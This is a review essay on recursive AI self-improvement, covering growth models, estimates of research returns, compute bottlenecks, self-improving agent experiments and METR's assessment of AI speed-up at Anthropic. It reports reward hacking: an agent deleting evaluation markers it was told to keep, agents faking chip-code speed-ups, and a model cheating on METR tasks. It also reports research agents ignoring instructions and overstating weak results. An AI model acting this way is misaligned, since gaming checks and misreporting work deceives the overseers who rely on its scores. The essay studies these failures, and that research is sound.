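The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a simple case in 1985. Suppose that AIs take over the work of doubling computer speeds, and that the first doubling takes two years. They then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + 0.5 + … converges to 4, so computer speed becomes infinite at year 4.

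The roboticist Hans Moravec later showed that the speed does not have to double each time. It is enough for generation n to be n² times as fast as the first, though n times as fast would be too slow.

Now suppose that no round can take less than three months, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The doublings finish at years 2, 3, 3.5, 3.75 and 4, so computers are 32 times as fast by year 4. Growth from then on is extremely fast but only exponential, with speed rising 16-fold every year and reaching 512 times the original by year 5.

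Ord thinks a minimum generation time of this kind is likely. An AI agent can rewrite the software around its model (its scaffold) in seconds, but a better scaffold helps only so much if the model stays the same. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to today's chip-printing technology could take decades. Ord expects progress to speed up as AI shortens each generation, then continue at a fast exponential rate, and finally level off.

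Forethought is more optimistic about shortening the rounds. If training becomes 30 times more efficient, a company could make each run three times shorter and still train a system with ten times as much effective compute. Repeating this would bring training time towards zero. This works only while large efficiency gains continue, and it shortens only the training part of each round. A minimum generation time seems more plausible. It would rule out only singular growth, and a 512-fold gain in five years would still be enormous.

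Accelerating growth is therefore weak evidence of a coming singularity. If a system improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the next, its growth rate could keep rising by 10 percentage points a month forever without A becoming infinite. Ord recommends that governments consider requiring AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the later stage of reinforcement learning.

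### Conditions for self-sustaining acceleration

AI progress could be dramatic even without singular growth. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without more human researchers, computing power or other outside inputs. They call this "self-sustaining acceleration" and reserve "intelligence explosion" for growth to infinity in finite time.

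Their condition uses elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity that results from a 1% change in another. In words, the condition is:

direct effect + (effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability) > 1

The direct effect is how much a 1% rise in algorithmic efficiency changes the rate of further improvement when nothing else changes. It is below 1 if ideas get harder to find. The bracketed part is the loop through AI itself, in which more efficient algorithms make more capable models that speed up research. If the direct effect is 0.4, the loop has to contribute more than 0.6 for the total to exceed 1.

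Bottlenecks can weaken this loop as AI improves. Human labour becomes a bottleneck if AI agents lack the judgement to choose good research directions. Computing power can run short for experiments, training new models or running the AI researchers. Data is a more disputed bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found most algorithmic improvements let models learn more from the same data, and an essay arguing that most algorithmic progress is really improvement in the data.

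AI may also be good at improving only part of the process. Suppose that two computations each use half of a system's computing power. If AI reduces the computing power needed for one to almost nothing but cannot improve the other, overall efficiency only about doubles. Cunningham and colleagues call this a growth spurt, which could look like self-sustaining acceleration until the easy gains run out.

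An acceleration could also be limited to work such as programming, where a computer can check the results. Meeting the condition for acceleration requires only the skills that improve algorithms, so it would not guarantee superintelligence.

Money could strengthen a research loop that is too weak to sustain acceleration by itself. Better AI brings in revenue or investment, which pays for more chips and data, which lead to better AI. Cunningham and colleagues show that acceleration is self-sustaining if three contributions add up to more than 1: the research loop, spending on training and data, and spending on experiments and on running AI researchers. If the research loop contributes 0.7, the other two must together contribute more than 0.3. The authors expect loops through the wider economy to be slower than loops through software.

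They also roughly estimate whether the condition holds now, leaving out the economic loops. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. By their calculation, each point on the index must raise research productivity by at least 15% for the condition to hold. The most generous reading of surveys of Anthropic staff gives about 9%. They conclude that acceleration is not yet self-sustaining, but that the loop seems to be getting stronger.

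That conclusion depends on how fast algorithms are improving. Cunningham and colleagues assume that efficiency triples each year, but they also cite an estimate that it grows tenfold. Using the tenfold estimate in their formula, with everything else unchanged, lowers the threshold to about 7%, which is below the 9% figure. The 9% figure is probably too high, so this does not show that self-sustaining acceleration has begun, but the margin is too small to rule it out.

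The threshold for self-amplification in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, by Mikhail Burtsev, is closely related and depends on a single number:

R_AI = χa/σ

Here a is how much a gain in AI capability could raise the productivity of later research. Some of that benefit is lost, for instance when nobody has time to test a promising idea, and χ is the fraction that remains. σ is how quickly further progress becomes harder. If R_AI is above 1, each small gain leads to a larger one in the next round, while below 1 the gains shrink toward zero.

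Adding researchers or chips can speed up progress without changing R_AI, but it cannot make the amplification arbitrarily fast. If R_AI is 1.5 and improvements take six months to feed back into research, a small gain can grow by at most a factor of 1.5 every six months, however much research the company does.

Self-amplification can also be temporary. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, R_AI starts at 0.75, rises to about 1.06 as more of AI's work gets used, and falls again as the remaining problems become harder. AI still reaches human level after about 13 years instead of 24, and then takes about 12 years instead of 72 to reach superintelligence. Burtsev chose the strength of the feedback for illustration, so these figures are not forecasts, but they show that a brief period slightly above the threshold can have large effects.

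Several laboratories can cross the threshold together even if none could cross it alone. Suppose that a gain at one of two similar laboratories leads to a later gain 0.7 times as large at the same laboratory and one 0.4 times as large at the other. Each laboratory alone has a multiplier of 0.7, which is below 1, but the pair has a multiplier of 0.7 + 0.4 = 1.1. The resulting explosion would be widely spread, which is compatible with Hanson's objection.

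### Estimates of the returns to research

Economists estimate the returns to research by comparing how fast software has improved with how fast the research effort behind it has grown. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) did this for five kinds of software. The table combines its results with central estimates reported by Forethought.

| Field | Central estimate | 90% interval |
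|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 | not given |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2 to 3.1 |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5 to 3.7 |
| Boolean satisfiability solvers | 3.5 | 1.3 to 6.9 |

Most of the central estimates are above the threshold of 1, but satisfiability solvers, which are programs for logic puzzles, are the only case where the whole interval is above it. The best data, from the chess program Stockfish, give the lowest estimate. Even with these data, Erdil and colleagues could not correct for the possibility that research effort and progress influence each other, so they describe the evidence that effort drives progress as weak.

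Eth and Davidson, writing for Forethought, estimate the returns for current AI software at between about 1 and 4. They reached this range by raising the historical figures to account for improvements made after training and for new abilities that efficiency measures miss. They suggest that each adjustment might double the estimate. Both adjustments are judgements, and the upper end of the range depends heavily on them. Eth and Davidson then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 for a world in which computing power stops growing.

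Language models are the most relevant case, but data on them are poor. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The Software Intelligence Explosion Debate Needs Experiments*, began by measuring research effort as the number of published papers, and got a central estimate above 1. But counting papers on language leaves out ideas from other fields. For example, the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, uses a technique inspired by computer vision.

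They also used OpenAI's growth after late 2022 to estimate returns. Its spending on computing power rose about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of language-model training improved about threefold. Giving computing power two-thirds of the weight produces returns of about 0.96. This measure leaves out academic research, which has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI, so including it would raise the estimate.

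The OpenAI calculation divides one growth rate by another, which is reliable only if software has been improving at a steady rate. When Erdil and colleagues tested this shortcut on chess, it probably overestimated the returns substantially. A figure of 0.96 is therefore too uncertain to show which side of the threshold language models are on.

The newest estimates, from October 2026, treat efficiency and capability separately. Tadepalli puts the returns at 1.07 for efficiency, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52, and at 3.45 for capability, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22. Both must exceed 1 for an explosion to occur. When Tadepalli simulated the model many times with inputs drawn from their likely ranges, 49% of the runs ended in an explosion. Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of them.

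The capability estimate relies on the time horizon published by the evaluation organisation METR, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that an AI system completes half the time. Ord warns that this measure could go to infinity once a system became perfectly reliable at one range of computer tasks, even if it still lacked creativity or the ability to keep learning. Tadepalli's figure may therefore overstate how quickly AI is taking over the less routine parts of research.

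Most of the uncertainty, however, comes from how fast efficiency is improving. Published estimates of this rate differ by a factor of ten. In Tadepalli's simulations, none of the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress ended in an explosion, but 85% of the fastest fifth did. AI companies could narrow this range by publishing how much computing power they use to train their models. Forecasters have based timelines on mathematical models of this kind, so those timelines have the same uncertainty.

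### Can researchers make up for missing chips?

Nearly all the evidence on software progress comes from years when computing power was growing rapidly. Researchers may have discovered better algorithms partly because they could run more and larger experiments every year. If so, a large number of automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would achieve much less than the historical figures suggest.

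*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, shows that the conditions for an explosion depend heavily on how easily research labour can replace computing power. If the substitution is easy, an explosion requires only that λ is greater than β, as in the basic model. If the two are strong complements, an explosion would require ideas to get easier to find as AI improves, and in that case human researchers alone could have caused one. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible.

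In a middle case, labour always helps but chips account for a fixed share of research output. Ho and Whitfill put that share at about two-thirds for OpenAI. The returns to research then fall to a third of their previous value, which brings all their central estimates below 1.

Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily computing power and employees can replace each other, using the choices OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek made between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries over those years. If a company responds to such a change by buying far more computing power per employee, the two are good substitutes. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 for substitutes and below 1 for complements.

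Their basic model gives an elasticity of 2.58 (standard error 0.34), so labour and computing power look like strong substitutes. Their other model measures computing power by the number of experiments a company can run at nearly the size of its largest model. It gives an elasticity of −0.10 (standard error 0.18). An elasticity cannot be negative, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

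The two results conflict because computing power became cheaper per unit, while near-frontier experiments became more expensive as the largest models grew. Whitfill and Wu have better data for the basic model. But if that model were right, adding the size of training runs to the calculation should not have changed the answer. The answer changed completely, which favours the view that large experiments are a bottleneck.

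The data are too thin to support a firm conclusion either way. There are only 27 yearly observations, and staff counts include people who do no research. Whitfill and Wu assumed that research used a third as much computing power as training for every company and year, based on a single report about OpenAI in 2024. A later estimate cited by Cunningham and colleagues says that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio stayed constant, but if it changed over the decade, both elasticity estimates could be wrong. The later paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

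Forethought gives several reasons to think AI researchers could work around a shortage of chips. More efficient algorithms let each experiment use less computing power, so fixed hardware can run more of them. Small experiments can also predict the results of large ones, as when OpenAI forecast some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the computing power. AI researchers could also catch bugs before a run begins, stop a run as soon as the result is clear, or focus on improvements that need little computing power, such as better prompting.

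Whitfill and Wu observe that better algorithms raise the effective size of the largest models by the same factor as they raise the effective computing power available for research. The number of frontier experiments a company can run therefore stays the same. This weakens the argument that better algorithms speed up research by reducing the computing power each experiment needs. Researchers can avoid this problem by forecasting from small experiments, provided that the forecasts work for new kinds of algorithm.

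Better algorithms may not always help without more chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite research which found that recent algorithmic progress has helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme case, an improved algorithm would bring no benefit until a company had enough chips to use it. But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large runs because companies were planning large runs. If the supply of chips stopped growing, researchers would have a reason to look for algorithms that suit small runs.

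A bottleneck could also take effect late. In *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson considers a case where labour and computing power are mild complements. Even an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could then speed up software progress only about 30-fold, which would prevent singular growth but still be very fast.

Experiments could help settle the dispute. Ho and Whitfill propose randomly assigning researchers different computing budgets and comparing how much each group improves the software. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper version that uses AI agents in place of some human researchers. They also suggest asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the staff or twice the chips. But checking whether the resulting improvements work on the largest models would take a full-scale training run, which very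 few organisations can afford.

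## Experiments in which AI systems improve AI

Most software that improves AI runs the same loop. A language model proposes a change, and the system runs the changed version, scores it, and keeps or discards the change according to a rule. People usually write the scoring program and the rule beforehand, and the loop can then run for days without them.

Experiments differ in what the loop can change. Some loops change training data or weights, the numbers inside a model that training adjusts. In STaR, a method that Liu and colleagues describe, a model writes out its reasoning on many problems, a filter keeps the good attempts, and the model trains on them. Other loops change the code of an agent's scaffold, including its prompts, tools and memory. A loop can also change infrastructure, such as the programs that assign jobs to machines in a data centre. Rewriting code is far cheaper than retraining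 a large model, so the best-known experiments have not changed the weights.

The score used to choose changes limits what any such loop can achieve. Once an agent has learned everything a fixed test can measure, progress slows or stops, according to the University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026). An agent may also find ways to raise its score without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The most informative results therefore come from held-out tests, which use tasks that were not used to choose the changes.

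### From proof to trial and error

In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber described a much stricter loop, the Gödel machine. It could rewrite any of its own code, but only after proving that the rewrite would increase its expected success. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that nobody found a feasible way to build one before the arrival of language-model agents, which do without the proof. Proof is impractical because the effect of a change depends on messy details, such as whether a new testing tool might help a particular coding agent or confuse it.

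*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, May 2025) replaced the proof with a test. The system starts with one coding agent that has a tool for running commands and another for viewing and overwriting files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that the parent failed and suggests one improvement. The parent writes that improvement into its own code to produce a child, which then takes a coding test. Any child that can still edit code joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

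Keeping weak agents helped. Two ancestors of the best agent in the main run scored below their own parents. A version that had no archive and always built on the latest working agent made almost no progress.

Over 80 rounds with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the underlying model, the score rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of repair tasks from real software projects. One influential change let the agent replace a single passage in a file instead of overwriting the whole file. Later agents made several attempts at a task and used a model to choose the best one.

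The most important comparison for recursive gain is a run in which the original agent did all the rewriting, so its children could improve while the rewriter stayed fixed. That run reached 39%, which accounts for 19 points of the full system's 30-point gain. Letting the rewriter improve added the other 11. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, the fixed-rewriter version reached 28% and the full system 38%. Three runs of the full system there averaged 40.7% with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so luck probably does not explain the gap.

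The share of children that could still edit code is a more direct sign that the rewriters improved. It was 51% in the full system and 32.5% under the frozen rewriter, so improved agents apparently broke their descendants less often.

This is evidence of recursive gain, but in a favourable setting. Repairing software and rewriting a coding agent need almost the same skill, so progress at one should help with the other. Much of the system making the improvements also stayed fixed, including the archive, the rule for choosing parents and the o1 model that made suggestions. Spending wasn't equal either. The full SWE-bench run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the frozen version cost about $10,000. More money might not have helped the frozen version much, since its gains had tapered off early.

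The headline scores come from tasks that also guided the search, which can flatter the winner. The best Polyglot agent scored 38% on the 50 tasks used for selection but 30.7% on the full test, although the starting agent scored about 14% on both. The transfer results are mixed:

- With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its model, the best SWE-bench agent scored 59.5%, against 19% for the starting agent.
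- The same agent, with no Polyglot tasks in its history, scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the starting score.
- The best Polyglot agent scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, up from 20%.
- Changing the model inside the Polyglot agent left gains of only 1.3 and 1.2 points over the starting agent.

Zhang and colleagues count the last result as evidence of generality too, but gains that small are hard to tell from noise.

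A separate run produced a clear case of reward hacking. The goal was to stop the model from inventing tool results, such as claiming that a program had passed tests that nobody had run. The agent's code printed markers around each genuine tool call, and the scoring software counted an invented result whenever the model copied those markers into its own text. One agent deleted the markers, despite an instruction to leave them alone, and earned a perfect score without solving the problem of invented results.

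A high-scoring agent does not necessarily produce good descendants, and later systems have tried to fix this weakness in the search. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, described in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), judges agents by how well their descendants perform, which comes closer to measuring skill at improvement than an agent's own test score does.

### AlphaEvolve and Google's infrastructure

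Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve (2025) applies the loop to almost any program with a measurable result. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies instructions, a starting program and an evaluator. Language models then propose changes to programs drawn from a database, the evaluator compiles and ranks the results, and the best correct versions go back into the database. The search keeps a variety of programs for much the same reason that the Darwin Gödel Machine keeps its archive.

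*Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026) reports that AlphaEvolve improved Google's own computing in two ways. It wrote a short rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources worldwide. It also sped up chip code that multiplies matrices during the training of Gemini, Google's family of language models. This code has to cut large matrices into tiles that suit the chip, and AlphaEvolve's way of cutting them made the code 23% faster on average than it was with the method human experts had designed.

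The scheduling result is especially convincing because it is a saving across working data centres, not just a benchmark score. The 23% figure needs more careful interpretation because it applies to one piece of code. If that code took up a tenth of training time, training would finish only about 2% sooner.

AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini, so these gains feed back. More efficient training could lead to a better Gemini, which could propose better programs. But the effect is indirect, and a saving of a few per cent in training would be difficult to detect in the quality of those programs. To demonstrate recursive gain, Google would need to show that AlphaEvolve found later improvements faster because of its earlier ones. People also chose the problems and wrote the evaluators, so AI improved AI infrastructure while humans still directed the research.

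### AIDE²: one agent rewriting another

The company Weco AI announced AIDE² on 14 July 2026, according to *AIDE²* (2026), a blog post by the software firm Noqta. Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) published the full account in September, in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*.

AIDE² consists of two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent works on tasks such as training a model, improving an algorithm for a hard puzzle, or improving another agent's scaffold. In the outer loop, a second agent reads the first agent's code and results, then rewrites the code. The inner agent ran on Gemini 3 Flash and the outer agent on Claude Opus 4.7.

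The inner agent sees a public score as it works, but the outer loop chooses which version to keep based on its score on private data that the inner agent never sees. About a quarter of the rejected rewrites that ran successfully had beaten the current best agent on the public score, so the private score probably prevented many bad choices. Each task also has a fixed dollar budget covering both the language model and computing, so an agent cannot get a better grade just by spending more.

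Over eight days, the outer agent proposed 99 rewrites, and the loop kept seven. The best agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own production agent, which its staff had developed over two years, scored 0.749. Two other full runs kept only two and four rewrites.

Srikanth and colleagues then compared the agents on four held-out benchmarks. Higher is better in every row.

| Benchmark | Starting agent | Agent from step 47 | Agent from step 85 | Weco's human-built agent |
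|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 1,536 | 1,713 | 1,790 | 1,511 |
| MLE-Bench (machine-learning contests) | 0.678 | 0.730 | 0.722 | 0.708 |
| WeatherBench 2 (weather forecasting) | 0.262 | 0.798 | 0.793 | 0.404 |
| FML-Bench (research code) | 15.0% | 19.7% | 19.9% | 19.6% |

The starting agent was a stripped-down version of an older Weco system, so the human-built agent is the fairer comparison. The improved agents clearly beat the human-built agent on the programming contests. On FML-Bench, the differences are well within the margin of error. The difference on the weather task looks large, and no weather task had influenced the search. But this is a single task with three attempts per agent, and the human-built agent's attempts varied widely.

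Much of the gain seems to come from better use of the budget. The starting agent always refined its highest-scoring program and pasted its whole history into every prompt. The final agent divided its effort among five strategies, such as cautious edits or complete rewrites, and read a short summary of earlier attempts. By the end of a run, its prompts were typically 7 to 50 times shorter than the starting agent's, which left money for more attempts.

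On ALE-Bench, the cheap Gemini 3 Flash in the final scaffold outscored Claude Fable 5 in the starting scaffold, 1,858 to 1,796, on the same $20 budget. But on MLE-Bench, Fable 5 performed about equally well in either scaffold, so a better scaffold may matter less with a stronger model.

Reward hacking fell during the run, although the grade did not measure it directly. The researchers asked agents to speed up pieces of chip code, then put the code into real training programs. They counted a case as reward hacking if the code crashed or kept less than half of its speed-up. The starting agent did this in 55% of 38 cases, the final agent in 32% and the human-built agent in 39%. Weco's July figures, as Noqta reports them, were 63%, 34% and 42%, so the exact rates are uncertain, but the order is the same. The final agent and the human-built one differ by only about three cases.

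The final agent also repaired a scoring program that had been failing every test case whenever one failed. This was helpful, and the agent could have exploited the fault instead, but part of the rise in the grade may come from the repair rather than from better research. The held-out benchmarks avoid this problem.

AIDE² is weaker evidence of recursive gain than its name suggests. Its research agent improved during the eight-day run, but the same human-built agent did all the rewriting. The frozen version of the Darwin Gödel Machine also used an improver that did not change.

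The researchers tested the next step in what they call the ignition test. They put the agent from step 47 into the outer loop and compared it with the human-built agent. Each made three runs of 50 steps, all starting from the same research agent. The average final grades were 0.780 for the AI-written improver and 0.782 for the human-built one. The AI-written improver reached that level in roughly 20 steps and the human-built one in roughly 40, but the runs varied widely, and Srikanth and colleagues call the result inconclusive. They say that a decisive comparison would be prohibitively expensive. At the July launch, Weco said that it did not think its system was near an intelligence explosion.

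### Research tasks with an automatic score

Another way to study the AI route is to test how well models do AI research tasks. This measures the skill a self-improvement loop would need, without requiring one.

OpenAI has an internal set of such tests, the RSI (recursive self-improvement) Index. The tasks include debugging research systems, speeding up chip code, running machine-learning experiments and improving another model. In mid-2026, GPT-5.5 scored 41.7% and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 57.9%. Despite its name, the index measures research skill, not recursion. Sol's score also doesn't mean it could do 57.9% of OpenAI's research, because the company chose the tasks and how to weight them.

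In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published on 9 July, OpenAI rated Sol below its "High" threshold for AI self-improvement. In June, METR (2026) had also judged that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research and development. METR struggled to measure Sol's capabilities because the model cheated on some tasks. Excluding those attempts, METR estimated a time horizon of 71 hours, with a 95% interval from 13 to 11,400 hours.

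Vals AI's *Vals RSI Index*, a separate benchmark from August 2026, includes newer models and covered 27 models by the autumn. It gives each model four research problems, with 12 to 30 hours for each, and a fixed amount of computing. A score of 0 means no improvement on the starting point, 0.5 matches a reference result, and 1 is a theoretical best.

| Task | Start | Best result | Reference | Best model | Score | Cost |
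|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compress 100 MB of Wikipedia (bits per byte, lower is better) | 2.92 | 1.25 | 1.24 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.50 | $443 |
| Train a small language model (bits per byte, lower is better) | 1.37 | 0.82 | 0.85 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.54 | $294 |
| Improve an AI judge's scaffold (agreement with human graders) | 50% | 81.5% | 93.6% | GPT-6 Sol | 0.23 | $320 |
| Improve a 35-billion-parameter model at financial questions (score) | 35.4% | 44.5% | 59.4% | Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.35 | $540 |

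Fable 5.2 averages about 0.38 over the four tasks, and GPT-5.6 Sol averages 0.24. The newer models are clearly better, but the references vary in difficulty. The reference for language-model training comes from a 2019 paper, and today's models can draw on methods published since. Vals AI found that the strongest entries mostly combined and tuned known techniques. That can still be valuable, because much ordinary AI engineering is work of this kind.

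The last task comes closest to the loop in Good's argument, because an AI system has to improve the weights of another. Only seven of the 27 models raised the score, and many lowered it. Claude Opus 5 found that the model it was training left out a required piece of information in about 84% of its early searches, and raised the score by writing training examples aimed at that mistake. Claude Fable 5.1 trained two new versions, rejected both after testing them, and got a better score by giving the original model clearer instructions.

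Models that ran more experiments did not always get better results. In language-model training, GPT-5.6 Sol recorded 114 trials and finished behind most of the other models, while Fable 5.1 recorded 47 and came fourth. Each model made only one attempt at each task, so small differences in rank mean little.

### Questions without an automatic score

Much AI research can't be measured by a single score. Researchers have to choose a question, decide what evidence would answer it, and recognise when an approach has failed. Developers have tried to test these abilities by submitting AI-written papers for peer review, and a few have been accepted. But when the machine-learning conference NeurIPS sent some of its submissions to two separate committees, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions. Developers can also submit many papers and announce only the ones that are accepted.

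Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, introduced a method called shadow evaluation. They took the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8. The agents had six days, $3,000 for the language model, additional computing credits, and web access. They could not look up the answers because the submissions were unpublished. The researchers who wrote the submissions then reviewed the agents' papers as they would any conference submission.

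The authors rejected both papers, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had completed all the engineering without help and proposed research directions similar to the authors' own. But the agents tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as real findings.

Lack of time or money does not seem to explain the failures. Both agents spent less than half of their language-model budget and stopped with hours to spare. Both abandoned their most ambitious aims within the first ten hours and never fundamentally changed course after that. They also ignored instructions about how long to explore and how long the papers could be.

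Lack of feedback doesn't explain them either. The agents sent their drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times, and the reviewers never accepted one. The reviews identified many of the faults that the human authors later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats to the text when they needed to design a better experiment. An automatic score for research papers might not have been enough, because a loop that makes small changes can keep improving a weak study's wording without ever replacing the study.

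The evidence is limited because it covers only two papers, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them. There was also no human comparison, and a capable researcher given six days might have failed too, since the original authors had worked on their questions for months. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's Codex software had nearly all the same faults, so the first scaffold was probably not their main cause. Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, on more papers.

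Open-ended research still differs sharply from the work in AIDE². When a computer can score each attempt in minutes or hours, an agent with poor judgement can make progress by trying a hundred ideas and keeping seven. Open-ended research allows far fewer attempts, and a bad choice of question can waste all of them. Der Spiegel (2026) similarly argues that a self-improvement loop may halt after its first turn if the AI cannot tell whether its own work is good.

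This division matters for the theory of returns, because automating only the scorable part of research would leave the rest as a bottleneck. But people make open questions scorable whenever they design a good benchmark, and AI may learn to do that too.

### A decisive test of recursive gain

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey by Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), concludes that some systems have become better at producing later updates, but only in limited settings, and that no study has established reliably accelerating self-improvement. The Darwin Gödel Machine is an example of this limited progress. Stronger evidence would require an experiment that directly compares how well different systems make improvements.

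The basic experiment would give an early agent and one of its descendants identical copies of a third agent to improve. Both would use the same underlying model and have the same money and time. The experimenters would then grade the two results on tasks that had not influenced either improver. The copies need to be identical because better agents are usually harder to improve. If each improver worked on its own latest version, a skilled one could look worse because it had the harder job.

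The ignition test had almost this form but too few runs. By a common rule of thumb, detecting a difference as large as the typical variation between runs takes about 16 runs in each group. At the Darwin Gödel Machine's price of $22,000 a run, those 32 runs would cost about $700,000. That might be too expensive for a start-up or university group, but a large AI company could easily afford it.

One positive result would show recursive gain for a single generation. To find out whether the gains compound, the experimenters would make the winner the new improver, repeat the comparison several times, and record the time and cost of each round. They would also run a second series with the same budget but an improver that never changes. If the gap between the two series kept widening, the improvements would be building on one another, whereas a gap that settled at a constant size would mean that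 better improvers had given a one-off boost.

The tasks would also have to change, because a line of agents that had reached the top score on a fixed benchmark would appear to stop improving even if the agents were still getting better. Some of the new tasks should be open-ended questions that experts grade, since an agent could become much better at tuning code without getting any better at choosing what to study.

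The largest gap in the existing experiments is in testing whether an AI system can improve its underlying model. The Darwin Gödel Machine and AIDE² kept the model's weights fixed during their runs. A full test would have two successive models each train a new model with the same chips, data and time, and then compare the results.

The financial task in the Vals RSI Index is a small-scale test of how well AI systems can improve another model. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved no gain, Opus 5 raised the score from 35.4% to 42.2%, and Opus 5.5 raised it to 44.5%. Later models seem to be better at this task, but human researchers, additional chips and new data also helped to produce them. The benchmark does not measure how much of the progress came from earlier AI systems. Measuring that would require records of what people and AI systems each contributed at the companies that built the models.

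## What has been measured inside AI companies

Outsiders rarely see AI companies' records of how much AI contributes to their research. The main exception is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR had spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, trying to find out how much, if at all, AI was speeding up the company's research.

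According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's team was the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the company's models, mostly to analyse the data. The team saw scores for unreleased models, though Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, notes that they neither asked nor were allowed to try them.

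Most of the METR team concluded that, in October 2026, Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This applies to well-specified tasks, which have a clear goal and a result that someone can grade. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 times or 3 times as fast.

### The benchmark estimate

The main public evidence comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny reports that scores on this index have risen at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

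The uncertainty is wider than the interval suggests, because the interval covers errors in each model's score but not the choices made in the analysis. To combine benchmarks, an analyst has to assume how difficult their tasks are. A rise from 90% to 95% on a test could be a small step or a large one, depending on how hard the last questions are. When METR varied its assumptions, the estimate ranged from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9. According to Brinsa, most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. Better data may be hard to get, because Anthropic's newer models are approaching the maximum score on many of its benchmarks.

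Including models from all developers lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do. A period of slow progress at Anthropic before late 2025 could also make the later rise look steeper than it was.

A one-off jump can also look like faster growth. If a single breakthrough lifts every later model by the same amount, a line through the scores becomes steeper for a while, even if progress then continues at the old rate. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that the public models fit this pattern, with one jump at Claude Mythos, but points out that the unreleased models do not. Adding the newest of them raised the estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. That makes a lasting change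 more likely, though a year of data is too little to show how long it will last.

### What caused the acceleration

METR is confident that faster growth in the computing power used for training did not cause the acceleration. It guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026. If the rate of progress doubled, that would mean hiring and all other changes would have raised it to 1.2 times the old rate, and AI supplied the rest.

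The interviews gave some support to this view. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two of work, and that they tried far more ideas now that AI helped. But another said hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much of the speed-up came from AI. METR thinks other factors played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

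The research group Epoch AI found that progress on several measures of AI capability had already sped up in 2024, at about the time when reasoning models appeared. These models work through a problem in many written steps before they answer. A new method of this kind can speed up progress whether people or AI systems discovered it, so the timing of a speed-up does not settle whether AI systems caused it.

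Controlled experiments would be stronger evidence, but they are becoming harder to run. METR has studied how much AI speeds up software developers by comparing their work with and without it. METR (2026) reported in February that the study was missing many of the tasks on which AI would help most, and probably many of AI's most active users, so the measured speed-up was probably too low. METR attributed these gaps mainly to developers' rising expectations of AI, though it had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Even without these gaps, the study would measure how fast people finish tasks, and a company's models might not improve at the same pace.

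### What Anthropic redacted

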